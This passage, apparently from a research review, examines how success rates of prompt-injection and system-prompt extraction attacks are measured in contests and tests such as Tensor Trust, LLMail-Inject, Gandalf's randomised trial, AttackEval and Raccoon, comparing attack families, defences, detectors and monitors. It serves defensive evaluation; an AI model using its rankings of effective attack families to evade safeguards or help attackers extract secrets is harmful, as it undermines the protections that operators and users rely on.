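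*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game in which each player protects a virtual bank account with written instructions to a language model and tries to break into other players' accounts. The researchers took 3,912 distinct attacks that had probably worked, grouped them statistically by vocabulary, and merged the groups into 16 strategies. Direct requests were the most common strategy, with 374 attacks. But they left failed attacks out of this analysis, so the counts don't show how often each strategy succeeds, and direct requests may rank first only because more players tried them. They also describe their counts as very rough estimates.

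Immersive's report ranks techniques by how often players use them, and Tensor Trust ranks them by number of successful attacks. Neither ranking gives a technique's success rate, which requires both counts. Suppose players use technique A 1,000 times and succeed 20 times, and use technique B 50 times and succeed 10 times. A comes first in both rankings, even though it works 2% of the time and B works 20% of the time. Pangea provides neither count. It gives an example of a successful message for each of three broad classes of attack, which shows only that each class can work.

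Use and success also affect each other, because players copy what works. In Tensor Trust, players could read every attack on their own account, along with the model's reply and the result. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied copying in 563,349 records from June 2023 to February 2024. When an attack broke a player's defence, that player used the same text against someone else within a week in 10.0% of cases. The rate was 0.03% for attacks that were circulating among similar players at the time but that the player hadn't received.

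Copied attacks succeeded more often. Texts that attackers had received before first using them worked 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts that the attacker was the first to use. Players mostly copied texts that had already beaten a defence, so this difference doesn't show that copying makes someone a better attacker. Copying does let one effective text spread through a game and raise the apparent success rate of its whole family. The same family could do worse in a fixed test, where each text appears once.

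Defenders also learned from the records. Chen and colleagues found that after a player changed a broken defence, the success rate of close variants of the attack that had broken it fell by 24.5 percentage points more against that player than against others over the same periods. This estimate is based on only 203 break-ins for which the records allowed the full comparison. Toyer and colleagues had earlier found that the attackers' favoured techniques changed over time, from direct requests to a popular role play and then to a trick that exploited a quirk of one model. A technique's success rate in such a game therefore depends partly on when researchers measure it.

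### When partial success counts as failure

Of the 415,644 attacks on other players in Tensor Trust, 7.9% succeeded, but an attack can succeed without leaking protected data. Each defence consists of an opening instruction, a secret access code and a closing instruction. The model should reply "access granted" only when someone enters the code. An attack succeeds if the model replies with exactly those words, ignoring capitalisation and surrounding punctuation.

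Toyer and colleagues distinguish two ways to win. A hijacking attack makes the model grant access without the code, so it can succeed without revealing anything. An extraction attack gets the model to reveal the code or enough clues to guess it, and the attacker then enters the code. The game scores the leak as a failure and the later entry of the code as a success.

Chen and colleagues separated these outcomes in a sample of 245,829 cases in which a player received an attack text for the first time. They left out short texts and any that contained the access code. Under the game's rules, 5.6% of attacks succeeded. Another 2.9% failed but made the model print the access code, and in about two thirds of those cases the attacker entered the code within an hour. Counting both groups as successes would give a rate of 8.5%. For protected data, the 2.9% is more relevant, although it misses codes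 that the model revealed in altered form.

A further 3.9% were near-misses, in which the reply began with "access granted" but continued with other words. The game scored these as failures too, but a research assistant who didn't know the purpose of the study read 104 of them and judged that 69% granted access and another 29% partly did. After 58% of the near-misses, the same attacker broke in within an hour, nearly always with a different text. Counting both near-misses and leaks as successes would raise the success rate to 12.5%, more than double the rate under the game's rules.

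An attack on a chatbot that can act on a user's behalf can fail at more stages. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest built around a simulated email assistant. Participants attacked indirectly, by writing an email to the assistant's user in the hope that the assistant would read it and send an unauthorised message. Most of the defences tried to detect the attack, and one, called spotlighting, marked the emails as data and told the model not to obey them. The organisers disclosed how the defences worked, told participants which stages each submission had passed, and did not penalise failed attempts.

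An attack had to pass every stage in this table to succeed. The counts are rounded and come from the first phase of the contest (December 2024 to February 2025).

| Stage | Submissions remaining | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 371,000 | 100% |
| Assistant retrieves the email | 362,000 | 98% |
| No defence detects the attack | 180,000 | 49% |
| Assistant tries to send a message | 7,200 | 1.9% |
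| The message has the right address | 6,100 | 1.6% |
| The message has the right content | 3,000 | 0.8% |

The detectors let through about half of the submissions, but only 0.8% of all submissions achieved the attacker's goal. The bypass rate was therefore about sixty times the final success rate.

Detected attacks were more dangerous than undetected ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that 34,000 of the 183,000 detected submissions (19%) made the assistant try to send a message, compared with 4% of the undetected ones. About 21,400 of the detected submissions also got the address and content right. Without detection, the number of successes would have been about eight times as high. The difference in rates suggests that the features that made an email effective against the assistant also made it easier to detect.

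The 0.8% mostly measures how often attackers controlled the assistant's actions, because most of these successes weren't leaks. In three of the four scenarios, the attacker only had to make the assistant send a fixed word to a fixed address. In the fourth, the attacker had to obtain protected data, a profit forecast from another email in the database.

Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed attacks from the contest on other models, and the attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o and 23% against GPT-5. In this replay, an attempt to send a message counted as a success. That explains only part of the gap between these rates and the contest's, because only about 11% of submissions in the contest's first phase led to such an attempt, whether or not they were detected. The replayed attacks were probably a selection of the more effective ones.

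### Attempts, teams and defences

In Debenedetti and colleagues' 2024 contest, teams wrote both the defences and the attacks. The secret was a six-character string, and the chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. Teams submitted 72 defences. The organisers accepted 44 after testing whether the chatbot could still do ordinary tasks, which ruled out defences that refused every request.

The attackers opened 137,063 chats, and 5,461 of them, or 4%, led to a correct guess. When each team's chats with a given defence are counted as one attempt, 610 of 1,186 attempts succeeded, or 51%. Each of the 44 defences was broken by at least one team. A developer who saw only the 4% figure might therefore overestimate how well the defences worked.

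The rules help explain the low rate per chat. Teams could practise on each defence as much as they liked, with a different secret in place, and the total includes these chats. In the scored phase, teams lost points for each additional chat, so they were better off making mistakes during practice. A defence also lost 15% of its value each time a team broke it, which gave attackers a reason to focus on defences that others had failed to break.

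The published shares imply that attacks succeeded in about 3% of chats with one attacker message, 11% of those with four to seven, and between 5% and 6% of longer ones. Debenedetti and colleagues take the success of multi-message chats as evidence that single-message tests are inadequate, and several winning teams did describe attacks that depended on earlier messages. But attackers see each reply before deciding whether to continue, and they have more reason to continue a promising chat. Some of the difference would therefore appear even if the extra messages contributed nothing.

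A defence that stops most attackers may still fail against the best ones. *Thanks to everyone and congrats to the winners!* (2024), the organisers' results notice for the SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF, lists two teams that broke every defence except their own. One of them, WreckTheLine, broke more than 30 on the first day of scoring after preparing thoroughly during practice. Yet the two best defences, both by a team called Hestia, were broken only three times in total, and 30 of the 65 attacking teams never extracted a secret.

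All three winning defence teams put false secrets in the system prompt as decoys. Decoys suited this contest because each attacking team had only ten guesses per defence. They would also hinder a real attacker who can't check whether a stolen secret is genuine. But Debenedetti and colleagues found that some defences revealed the real secret indirectly. A filter could visibly change the chatbot's reply when it contained the real secret, so attackers could confirm a guess without using one of their ten.

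Abdelnabi and colleagues also had to distinguish attempts from teams in the email contest. Participants often developed an attack on one combination of scenario, model and defence, failing many times, and then used the finished attack on others. Counting attempts would make the first combination look harder than the rest, so the organisers also calculated a team success rate, the number of teams that solved a combination divided by the number that tried it.

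In the scenario with protected data and GPT-4o-mini, 60% of teams got past a text classifier, 53% got past spotlighting, 44% got past a detector that monitored the model's internal activity, and 32% got past a language model acting as a checker. With all the defences combined, 17% succeeded. These shares of teams are far higher than the 0.8% of submissions that succeeded across the first phase. The checker also did better than the classifier in a later test of the detectors on the collected attacks. The classifier was a commercial product from Microsoft, where several of the organisers worked, so the ranking didn't favour the company's own product.

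The team rate doesn't measure how much work a success took. Across the four scenarios, teams that eventually succeeded made an average of 89 submissions before first beating the classifier and 506 before first beating the checker. These averages exclude teams that gave up, and the counts varied enormously between teams. The difference suggests that the checker made attacks harder even when it didn't prevent them.

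In a second phase, in March and April 2025, nobody beat the full set of defences protecting GPT-4o-mini. This is the main exception to the pattern of every defence eventually being beaten, but its cause is uncertain because several things changed at once. The organisers updated the detectors, rewrote the instructions, added a filter for variants of earlier attacks, and dropped the two scenarios in which the assistant searched for emails, including the one with protected data. The participants were different too, and they made 90,916 submissions, about a quarter as many as in the first phase. The result also depended on the model, since at least three teams beat the full set when it protected Phi-3 instead.

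Some of the defenses made the assistant less useful. Spotlighting stopped almost every attack on Phi-3 when the assistant had to read many emails, but Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't handle the formatting. They also ran the detectors, with the contest settings, on 1,000 real emails from Enron. No single detector flagged more than 5.7% of them, but together the detectors flagged 10%.

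## A randomised trial of password extraction

In Pangea's contest, a lower success rate at a later level could be due to a stronger guardrail or a different group of players. Pfister and colleagues, of the AI security company Lakera, addressed this problem in their game Gandalf by assigning players to defences at random, as a clinical trial assigns patients to treatments. From 1 October to 7 November 2024, about 15,400 players sent about 280,000 prompts.

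### Three chatbots, three models and six levels

The software randomly assigned each player a type of chatbot, a model, and an order for the middle levels. The general chatbot answers any question, and the topic chatbot discusses only wizards. The summariser condenses whatever the player submits into one sentence. It stands in for indirect injection, because the model should summarise the submitted text and not obey it. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, all from OpenAI.

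Everyone started at level A and had to enter the password to move on. Level B came next, followed by the three C levels in random order and then level D.

| Level | Guardrails |
|---|---|
| A | None: the system prompt contains the password but no instruction to protect it |
| B | A short system prompt |
| C1 | Level B's prompt, plus a filter that searches the message and the reply for certain words |
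| C2 | Level B's prompt, plus a checker (a second call to the same model, which judges the message and the reply) |
| C3 | A long system prompt that describes forbidden behaviour in detail |
| D | The filter, the checker and the long prompt together |

The details of the defences depended on the chatbot. At C1, for example, the general chatbot's filter rejected messages that mentioned a password, while the topic chatbot's filter rejected messages that didn't mention wizards. Each level included a short description of roughly what defences players faced.

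Pfister and colleagues changed the odds of each assignment on 23 October, after looking at which combinations were short of data. Until then, 60% of players got GPT-3.5 and a third got the general chatbot; afterwards, the shares were 25% and 18%. Over the whole trial, players of the general chatbot were therefore somewhat more likely to face GPT-3.5 than players of the other two chatbots, so it is safer to compare the chatbots one model at a time.

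Random assignment also makes the groups alike only at the start. Players could leave the trial for the ordinary game at any time, and many did. Even when every visitor to the site landed in the trial first, it received only about 30% of all prompts.

### Who got through

This table gives the share of all players who passed each stage.

| Chatbot | A | B | C levels | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 89.3% | 62.4% | 24.4% | 0.7% |
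| Topic | 85.6% | 38.4% | 15.7% | 1.0% |
| Summariser | 87.8% | 25.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% |

The summariser was the hardest to beat and the general chatbot the easiest, and the order was the same for each model. Pfister and colleagues see this result as encouraging evidence that a chatbot with a narrow task is easier to defend.

The attacker failure rate, the share of sessions that end without a leak, counts only people who attacked the level in question:

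| Chatbot | Model | A | B | C1 | C2 | C3 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | GPT-3.5 | 10% | 21% | 52% | 15% | 82% | 81% |
| General | GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 38% | 66% | 56% | 88% | 100% |
| General | GPT-4 | 11% | 20% | 43% | 39% | 93% | 78% |
| Summariser | GPT-3.5 | 10% | 68% | 64% | 43% | 80% | 58% |
| Summariser | GPT-4o-mini | 14% | 81% | 55% | 88% | 92% | 83% |
| Summariser | GPT-4 | 13% | 53% | 57% | 82% | 99% | 75% |
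| Topic | GPT-3.5 | 13% | 34% | 48% | 34% | 58% | 78% |
| Topic | GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 73% | 41% | 75% | 63% | 80% |
| Topic | GPT-4 | 14% | 52% | 44% | 51% | 91% | 88% |

The two tables are not quite consistent. The paper describes the 24.4% in the first table as the share of players who passed all three C levels. But at least 82% of attackers failed at C3 of the general chatbot, whichever model they faced. If at most 18% of the 62.4% who passed level B beat C3, then at most about 11% of all players passed all three C levels. The 24.4% is more likely the share who passed at least one C level.

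This would also explain why the paper's success rates for level D are much lower than its failure rates imply. The paper reports that 2.9% of level D's players beat it with the general chatbot, 6.3% with the summariser and 6.4% with the topic chatbot. Going by the failure rates, success was as high as 42% for the summariser with GPT-3.5. The reported percentages are the last column of the first table divided by the C column. If the C column includes people who never reached level D, dividing by it makes the level look harder than it was for those who played it.

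At level A, between 10% and 17% of attackers failed although the chatbot had no guardrail. Pfister and colleagues think these attackers had misunderstood the game or lost interest. Some failures at later levels presumably have the same causes.

### Why the hardest level can look easier

In six of the nine rows, attackers failed less often at level D than at C3, even though level D adds two guardrails to C3's long prompt. This is because only players who had beaten all three C levels reached level D, whereas a player could face C3 straight after level B. With GPT-4 as the summariser, 99% of attackers failed at C3, and the few who succeeded needed 139 prompts on average. Those who went on to level D were therefore an exceptional group, and a quarter of them beat that level too.

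Levels C1 and C2 show the same effect. Each adds a further check to level B's prompt, so neither should be easier than level B for the same attacker. Yet in seven of the 18 comparisons, the failure rate is lower than at level B. The weaker players had already dropped out, and the rest had gained some practice.

Level D's results also come from very few people. No more than 1% of players beat it in any version, so there were at most about 160 winners across the whole trial. With GPT-4o-mini as the summariser, successful attackers needed an average of 2.0 prompts at level D, compared with 46.6 at C3. The level D average is oddly low and probably reflects only one or two winners.

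The random order makes the C levels much easier to compare. The long prompt usually stopped the most attackers. The checker, which used the same model as the chatbot it checked and tended to fail against the same attacks, did badly with GPT-3.5. Some selection remains, because a player who reaches C1 after beating C3 has passed a harder test than one who reaches C3 after beating C1. Counting only the first C level each player attacked would remove this difference. Other researchers could do this with Lakera's *gandalf rct subsampled*, a public extract of the trial data that includes each player's order of levels.

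Comparing models at the C levels is riskier. Level B was hardest with GPT-4o-mini, so the players who passed it with that model were probably better than those who passed it with the others. Pfister and colleagues acknowledge this and say the trial can measure only how much protection each C level adds to level B.

Until 21 October, the system prompt for C3 of the general chatbot mistakenly contained an incorrect password alongside the real one. Pfister and colleagues didn't investigate the effect but believe it was small. The error could have made this level harder, since the winning defences in the 2024 contest run by Debenedetti and colleagues used false secrets on purpose.

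A separate experiment avoids the selection problem by testing every guardrail on the same attacks. Pfister and colleagues took the last prompt of each session at the C levels of the general and topic chatbots, discarded those that level B blocked, and sent the rest to all three C defences. Of these prompts, 87% were blocked by at least one defence, but only 14.5% were blocked by all three. The guardrails therefore catch largely different attacks, which is stronger evidence for combining them than level D's failure rates. But nobody could adapt a prompt after it was blocked. The software also recognised blocks by looking for typical refusal phrases, so an unblocked prompt did not necessarily produce a leak.

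### Leaks from harmless prompts

A companion test to the trial measured how often the chatbots leak when nobody attacks them. Pfister and colleagues took 1,000 ordinary prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and wrote 60 legitimate prompts that resemble attacks, such as questions about codes and spelling. They sent all 1,060 to the general chatbot at every level and with every model.

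At level A, GPT-3.5 openly revealed the password in 3.9% of its replies and GPT-4 in 1.1%, while GPT-4o-mini never did. In one case, a user described how to arrange data in a tree, and the model thanked them and reminded them of the secret password. No model did this from level B onwards, so even a one-sentence instruction seems to prevent most such accidents. With no leaks in 1,060 replies, the upper limit of the Wilson interval is about 0.4%, so there could still be rare leaks that matter for a chatbot with millions of users.

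Other replies contained the password only as an ordinary word. When the password was "impeccable", for instance, a model praised a band's "impeccable musicianship". Counting these replies as leaks raises GPT-4's rate at level C3 from zero to 5.0%, and GPT-3.5's rate at level B from zero to 3.8%. A reader would have no reason to suspect that such a reply contains a secret, but a program that searches replies for the password would count it as a leak. Levels C1 and D have no such cases because their filter blocks any reply that contains the password.

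We can't conclude from these figures that the long prompt at C3 causes accidental mentions. Lakera's extract contains 18 passwords for the 18 combinations of level and chatbot, and some words come up more often than others in normal conversation. If everyone at a level had the same password, as the extract suggests, players could also have got it from a friend, and the game would count that as a successful attack.

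### Confounding and the adjusted success rate

Pfister and colleagues also wanted to know which of the nine attack families worked best. Dividing each family's successes by its uses would be misleading, because players choose techniques to suit the level. A direct request usually works at level A, so players use it there and switch to other techniques at harder levels. Direct requests can then have a high success rate mainly because players make them when the chatbot is easy to beat.

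The level is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the player's choice of technique and the chance of success. The model and the type of chatbot can be confounders too. Here is an invented example with two families and two levels:

| Family | Easy level | Hard level | Both levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 72 of 90 succeed (80%) | 1 of 10 succeeds (10%) | 73 of 100 succeed (73%) |
| Y | 9 of 10 succeed (90%) | 27 of 90 succeed (30%) | 36 of 100 succeed (36%) |

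Overall, X seems twice as effective as Y. Yet Y does better at both levels, and its overall rate is low only because most players used it at the hard level. To adjust for this, we average each family's two success rates with the same weights. Each level received 100 of the 200 prompts, so both weights are one half:

X: ½ × 80% + ½ × 10% = 45%

Y: ½ × 90% + ½ × 30% = 60%

The adjustment reverses the ranking. Pfister and colleagues apply the same idea to the trial and call the result the interventional attacker success rate. For attack family *a* and chatbot type *s*, the standard formula is

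adjusted rate(*a*, *s*) = Σ P(success | *a*, *s*, *z*) × P(*z* | *s*)

where *z* is a combination of level and model, and the sum runs over all such combinations. The first factor is the family's success rate against one combination, and the second is how common that combination is for that type of chatbot. The rate is "interventional" because it estimates the result of an experiment in which researchers step in and make attackers use family *a* against a randomly chosen combination. The estimate is right only if nothing else affects both the choice of technique and the outcome.

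### Which families came out ahead

The most successful attack families against the general and topic chatbots included requests for partial information, indirect requests, and fiction. Disguised input succeeded much less often against the topic chatbot than against the general one.

Telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions had an adjusted success rate of about 0.2 in the general chatbot and 0.5 in the summariser. The paper's sentence gives these two numbers in the opposite order, but the surrounding argument makes clear which number belongs to which application. Pfister and colleagues attribute the difference to the summariser's task, in which an attacker must first get the model to treat the text as an instruction.

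This contrast between chatbots is probably more reliable than the order of the families within each one, because the trial assigned the type of chatbot at random and there is a plausible mechanism. A single ranking for all chatbots would hide this large difference.

### Problems with the ranking

The trial randomised the defences, but players chose their own attack techniques, so the ranking of technique families is observational. The adjustment doesn't include the player's skill. Suppose experts succeed half the time and beginners a tenth of the time, whatever technique they use, and experts prefer fiction. Fiction will then have a higher success rate than other techniques at every level, even though the choice of technique makes no difference.

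Researchers can avoid this problem by running every technique on the same cases. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) reports such a test of indirect injection, in which each of 1,120 cases appears in one plain version and 12 altered ones. Player skill cannot distort that comparison, but the test also leaves out how skilled attackers adjust a technique to the defence. The paper states that its results don't establish a universal ordering of methods.

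The ranking also uses only the last prompt that each player sent at each level, or about 13% of all prompts. In a successful session, this is normally the prompt that worked, and the ranking leaves out the failed prompts before it. At C3 of the general chatbot, successful attackers sent between 28 and 35 prompts on average, depending on the model. If a technique works once in 20 tries and every player keeps using it until it works, its measured success rate will be 100%. The 0.5 for the summariser therefore doesn't mean that half of all messages telling it to disregard its instructions extracted the password.

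Using the last prompt can also change how the families rank. A player may collect several clues with one technique and get the final one with another, and only the last technique is credited. In a failed session, the last prompt is the one the player tried before giving up. If tired players tend to resort to a simple direct request, the failure is counted against that family, even though it belongs partly to the techniques they tried earlier. Pfister and colleagues chose last prompts because they wanted to study individual attacks rather than sessions, but whether a prompt comes last depends on how the session went.

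To assign the prompts to families, Pfister and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each family on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. They labelled 100 to 200 prompts per family by hand, mostly ones for which the classifier's output was uncertain. The paper doesn't report how accurate the classifiers were. Random mistakes would make the families look more alike than they are, while consistent mistakes could favour a particular family.

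Damianakis and Psounis point out that ordinary embeddings mainly capture a text's topic, which may not match how an attack works. Training on labelled examples can partly compensate for this, but without an accuracy figure we can't tell how well it did. Damianakis and Psounis checked their own language model's labels by hand on 300 records and found F1 scores of 0.97 for the broad classes and 0.92 for the finer techniques, where 1 is perfect agreement.

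The attack families would overlap even if every label were correct. A request for a poem that hints at the password counts as both fiction and a request for partial information. These were two of the most successful families against the general chatbot, and the adjusted rates can't show which element made such a request succeed.

Strategies overlap at least as much in a later contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Language models identified 27 strategies in the attacks, with an average of four per attempt. The paper ranks the strategies by average success rate, without an adjustment like the one for Gandalf. It also ranks them separately for each setting and each model family, so that a strategy doesn't look effective merely because attackers used it mostly on a vulnerable family.

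Pfister and colleagues left level D out of the ranking because it had too little data, so the ranking doesn't cover the combined defence. They don't mention leaving out level A, which has no guardrails. If the weights follow the number of sessions, level A counts most, because everyone started there. A family could then rank highly for beating an unprotected chatbot. The paper doesn't give the weights, which could decide the order of two families when one does better at easy levels and the other at hard ones.

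Some families were also too rare for a full adjustment. Some never appeared at certain levels, so they have no success rate there to average. Disguised input had so little data that Pfister and colleagues adjusted only for the level, not for the model.

The three models are also old. The newest dates from July 2024, and developers have since trained models specifically against these attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on machine-generated prompt injections, having used earlier versions of the method since GPT-5.2. Such training could weaken some families of attack much more than others, which would change the ranking as well as lower the rates. Pfister and colleagues later sent recorded prompts to a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, but they couldn't reliably detect passwords in disguised replies, and the test produced no new ranking.

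Nobody seems to have published a new ranking based on the trial data. Damianakis and Psounis fit the nine families into their own classification but don't measure how often each one succeeds. Other researchers have used Gandalf prompts as fixed tests of new defences. Zverev and colleagues took 140 prompts from a 2023 list that predates the trial, and *AprielGuard* (2025) includes prompts from the game in its comparison of guardrails.

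Lakera has published about 339,000 prompts and password guesses from the trial, so researchers could reanalyse it. The records give an anonymous player code, the model, the chatbot and the level. Researchers could use these to compare different techniques used by the same person against the same defence, which would remove much of the effect of player skill. They could also count every prompt instead of only the last, and hand-label a random sample to measure the classifiers' errors.

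## Tests with fixed lists of attack prompts

Gandalf's players chose their own techniques, so the success rate of a family of techniques partly reflected who used it and at which level. A static test avoids this problem because researchers write a list of attack prompts in advance, sort it by family and send every prompt to every defence. Each family's prompts are therefore spread evenly across the same defences, and the result doesn't depend on an attacker's skill or patience. Other researchers can also run the same list on a newer model to see what has changed.

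A fixed list of prompts doesn't test how a chatbot holds up against an attacker who learns from refusals. When Deep and colleagues let a program revise its attacks, it had fully broken only the unguarded chatbot after 25 rounds, but within 300 rounds it had extracted nearly everything from each chatbot whose defence relied on the model itself. A fixed list can't reveal that decline, but it can show which families of defences do better than others, provided that it treats them fairly and the researchers count leaks.

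### AttackEval's ranking

For *AttackEval*, Jackson Wang wrote 250 attack prompts, 25 in each of ten families, aimed at an assistant that handles only email. Wang tested them with no defence and then with each of three cumulative filters. The first blocks common attack phrases. The second also checks for signs of role play, disguised text and changes of topic. The third adds rules for requests unrelated to email, manipulative language, fiction and instructions inside structured data.

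This table gives the share of prompts that passed each filter, with a Wilson interval for the third.

| Family | First filter | Second filter | Third filter | 95% interval, third filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised input | 84% | 72% | 76% | 57–89% |
| Message split into parts | 64% | 52% | 52% | 33–70% |
| Flattery or promised praise | 64% | 52% | 48% | 30–67% |
| Appeal to distress or urgency | 56% | 56% | 44% | 27–63% |
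| False signal that the task is over | 52% | 36% | 32% | 17–52% |
| Threats | 48% | 48% | 32% | 17–52% |
| Fiction | 64% | 36% | 28% | 14–48% |
| Instruction to disregard earlier instructions | 36% | 24% | 24% | 11–43% |
| Instruction inside structured data | 24% | 24% | 16% | 6–35% |
| Role assignment | 68% | 28% | 12% | 4–30% |

With no defence, every attack family scores 100%, because Wang counts any prompt that reaches the model as a success. The assistant was a rule-based simulation with no language model behind the filter, so nothing could leak. The table therefore ranks the families by bypass rate alone.

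The paper nevertheless reports that even the most capable class of models remains vulnerable to disguised input, at 76%, while the rates for role assignment and for instructions to disregard earlier ones have fallen to 12% and 24%. All three figures are identical to those for the third filter. They are probably that filter's results relabeled, and they don't show how any real model would respond.

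### How firm the order is

Disguised input ranked first, with 19 of 25 prompts passing the third filter, and role assignments ranked last, with 3 of 25. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The order in between is much less certain. Disguised input leads split messages by only six prompts, and the 95% interval for that 24-point gap runs from about −2 to 50 points. The second and seventh families are also six prompts apart.

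These intervals probably understate the uncertainty. They are calculated as if the 25 prompts in each family were a random sample of all possible prompts of that kind, but Wang wrote them all. Someone else's 25 examples of flattery might share few words with Wang's. Some families would also rank differently if Wang had grouped the prompts differently. For example, flattery, distress and threats could form a single persuasion family, which would have passed the third filter 41% of the time.

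The ranking also depends on the filter's rules. Role assignment came second against the first filter and last against the third. Wang attributes the fall to its characteristic phrases, which the first filter did not look for but the later ones did. Wang chose both the attack wording and the patterns that the filters match, so a low score may only mean that the rules suited those examples. A developer whose filter has no rule for role assignment could see a very different ranking.

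The number of disguised prompts that passed rose from 18 with the second filter to 19 with the third. This doesn't fit the described design, because the third filter contains every check in the second and should block every prompt that the second blocks. Wang says the added checks can't read disguised text, which would explain why the number didn't fall, but not why it rose. Either the third filter drops or changes some earlier checks, or the test involves randomness that the paper doesn't mention. The discrepancy is only one prompt, but it makes the comparison between filters harder to trust.

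Wang's metrics don't include a false positive rate either. The third filter looks stricter than the first, but that may be partly because it blocks legitimate email requests that sound emotional or mention a story.

### Combined attacks, calculated and measured

Wang also gives success rates for pairs of families, the highest being 97.6%, and concludes that combining attacks comes close to guaranteeing success. No experiment produced these figures. Wang calculated them from the families' separate rates:

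combined rate = *P*₁ + *P*₂ − *P*₁ × *P*₂ + bonus

Here *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the two families' bypass rates. The bonus is an assumed number between 0.04 and 0.14, larger for techniques that seem to complement each other.

Without the bonus, the formula gives the probability that at least one of two independent attempts succeeds. But a combined attack is a single message, and if the filter blocks any message that matches any rule, that message must get past the rules for both techniques. If passing one set of rules is independent of passing the other, the probability of passing both is *P*₁ × *P*₂. For two techniques that each pass half the time, the formula gives 75% before the bonus, and the product gives 25%. Combining techniques can also make each more or less likely to pass, so only a measurement can show which figure is closer.

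*Raccoon*, a 2024 test of system-prompt theft, tried ten combinations of attacks on seven models. Under Wang's formula, every combination should succeed more often than either of its component attacks. Without a defence, that happened in only 7 of the 70 cases. With a defence, it happened in about 25 of 70, using whichever defence most favoured the combinations on each model. One entry in the results table is impossible, so the second total may be slightly off. The researchers suggest that combined attacks evade defences better but are harder for the model to follow, an effect that a simulated filter can't capture.

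### From bypass to working attack

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured both stages with the same 210 indirect injections, each at the end of an email or a table. Biswas ran them through three published detectors, one from ProtectAI and two from Meta, after setting each to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard collection. Biswas then gave all the injections to two small open models with no other defence. On the larger model, 41% of the injections worked, and on the smaller one, 43% did.

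These are the results for the larger model. The second column adds up the misses that Biswas reports for two groups of injections.

| Detector | Injections that got past | Share of those that worked | Share of all injections that got past and worked | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 68% | 38% | 26% | 40% |
| Meta, larger | 56% | 44% | 25% | 15% |
| Meta, smaller | 95% | 42% | 40% | 3% |

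Meta's larger detector has a clearly better bypass rate than ProtectAI's, but the two are almost equal in the fourth column. Meta's also produced fewer false positives, flagging 15% of harmless documents compared with 40% for ProtectAI's.

Injections that got past a detector worked about as often as those it caught. In the email contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues, however, detected submissions were more than four times as likely as undetected ones to make the assistant try to send a message. There is therefore no standard factor for converting a bypass rate into a success rate.

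Even the fourth column isn't a leak rate, because none of the injections on this list was designed to extract protected data. They were meant to change the model's output or insert scams and misinformation. When Biswas writes that detectors "leak" attacks, it means that the detectors let the attacks through.

### Tests that measure disclosure

*Raccoon* tested whether attacks could extract the system prompts of 197 custom chatbots that people had built with ChatGPT. It gave these prompts to seven models and ran 42 attacks from 14 families, first with no defence and then with each of 14 written defences in the system prompt. An attack counted as successful if the reply reproduced more than 80% of the system prompt's text in order.

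Against every undefended model, at least one attack worked on 84% or more of the system prompts. The effects of the written defences varied widely. The researchers took the success rate of the best of the three prompts in each attack family, then averaged these rates over the families. With the defences, this average fell from 54% to 1% on a GPT-4 model from November 2023, but only from 62% to 52% on the open model Mixtral. Testing without defences would have suggested that the two models were about equally vulnerable.

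*Raccoon* scores each attack family by the most successful of its three prompts. If the three worked 10%, 20% and 60% of the time, the family's score would be 60%, although the average is 30%. The researchers had also discarded prompts that were ineffective in preliminary tests. Their rates therefore measure how well a good example of each family works, while Wang's measure the share of one person's examples that get through. The *Raccoon* researchers report the same conclusions when they use averages instead.

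Like any text search, *Raccoon*'s scoring misses coded and translated answers. It therefore undercounts the successes of two attack families, translation and disguise. The disguise family includes both attacks that disguise the message and attacks that ask for a disguised answer.

Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, measured the kind of leak that *Raccoon* tends to miss. They asked seven models for their system prompts in 13 altered forms, and had another model judge whether each reply disclosed anything, including paraphrases and fragments. Averaged over the models, the results by family are:

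| Requested form of the answer | Before rewriting the system prompt | After |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data formats | 68% | 28% |
| Formats resembling logs or configuration files | 49% | 14% |
| Text with altered characters | 28% | 8% |
| Symbols | 10% | 2% |

These averages come from the rates for individual techniques, because the paper's own table of family averages mixes two ways of counting. For three models, the table gives the average over a family's techniques. For the other four, the figures are higher than that average and seem to be the share of system prompts that leaked under at least one technique in the family. On GPT-4.1-mini, for example, the published figure for altered characters is 41%, but the family's four techniques average 21%.

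The last column gives the rates after a model rewrote a short confidentiality instruction as explicit rules. The rates fell by more than half and their order stayed the same, whereas Wang's filters changed the order. A plausible reason is that the rewritten prompt forbids disclosure in any form, while each of Wang's filters targets particular patterns.

Sahu and colleagues wrote 80 system prompts and kept the 46 that no model disclosed when asked directly, so direct requests necessarily score zero in this test. Because the rates apply only to these 46 prompts, they can't show how much better disguised requests work than direct ones in general. Three models also seem to have been tested on fewer than 46 prompts, since their published rates are fractions with denominators of 29, 30 and 34.

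Each technique had only one wording. Sahu and colleagues noticed that adding a single word could change the success rate substantially, so a family's position may partly reflect how well the standard wording suited it. The judge's accuracy is also uncertain, because the paper describes a manual check of its verdicts but doesn't state how often the reviewers agreed with them.

### Secrets that some users may have

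In most of these tests, the model must keep a secret from everyone. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task. In each of 500 scenarios, the model was given a password and a piece of confidential information, and had to reveal the information only to users who supplied the password. A program searched the replies for exact matches.

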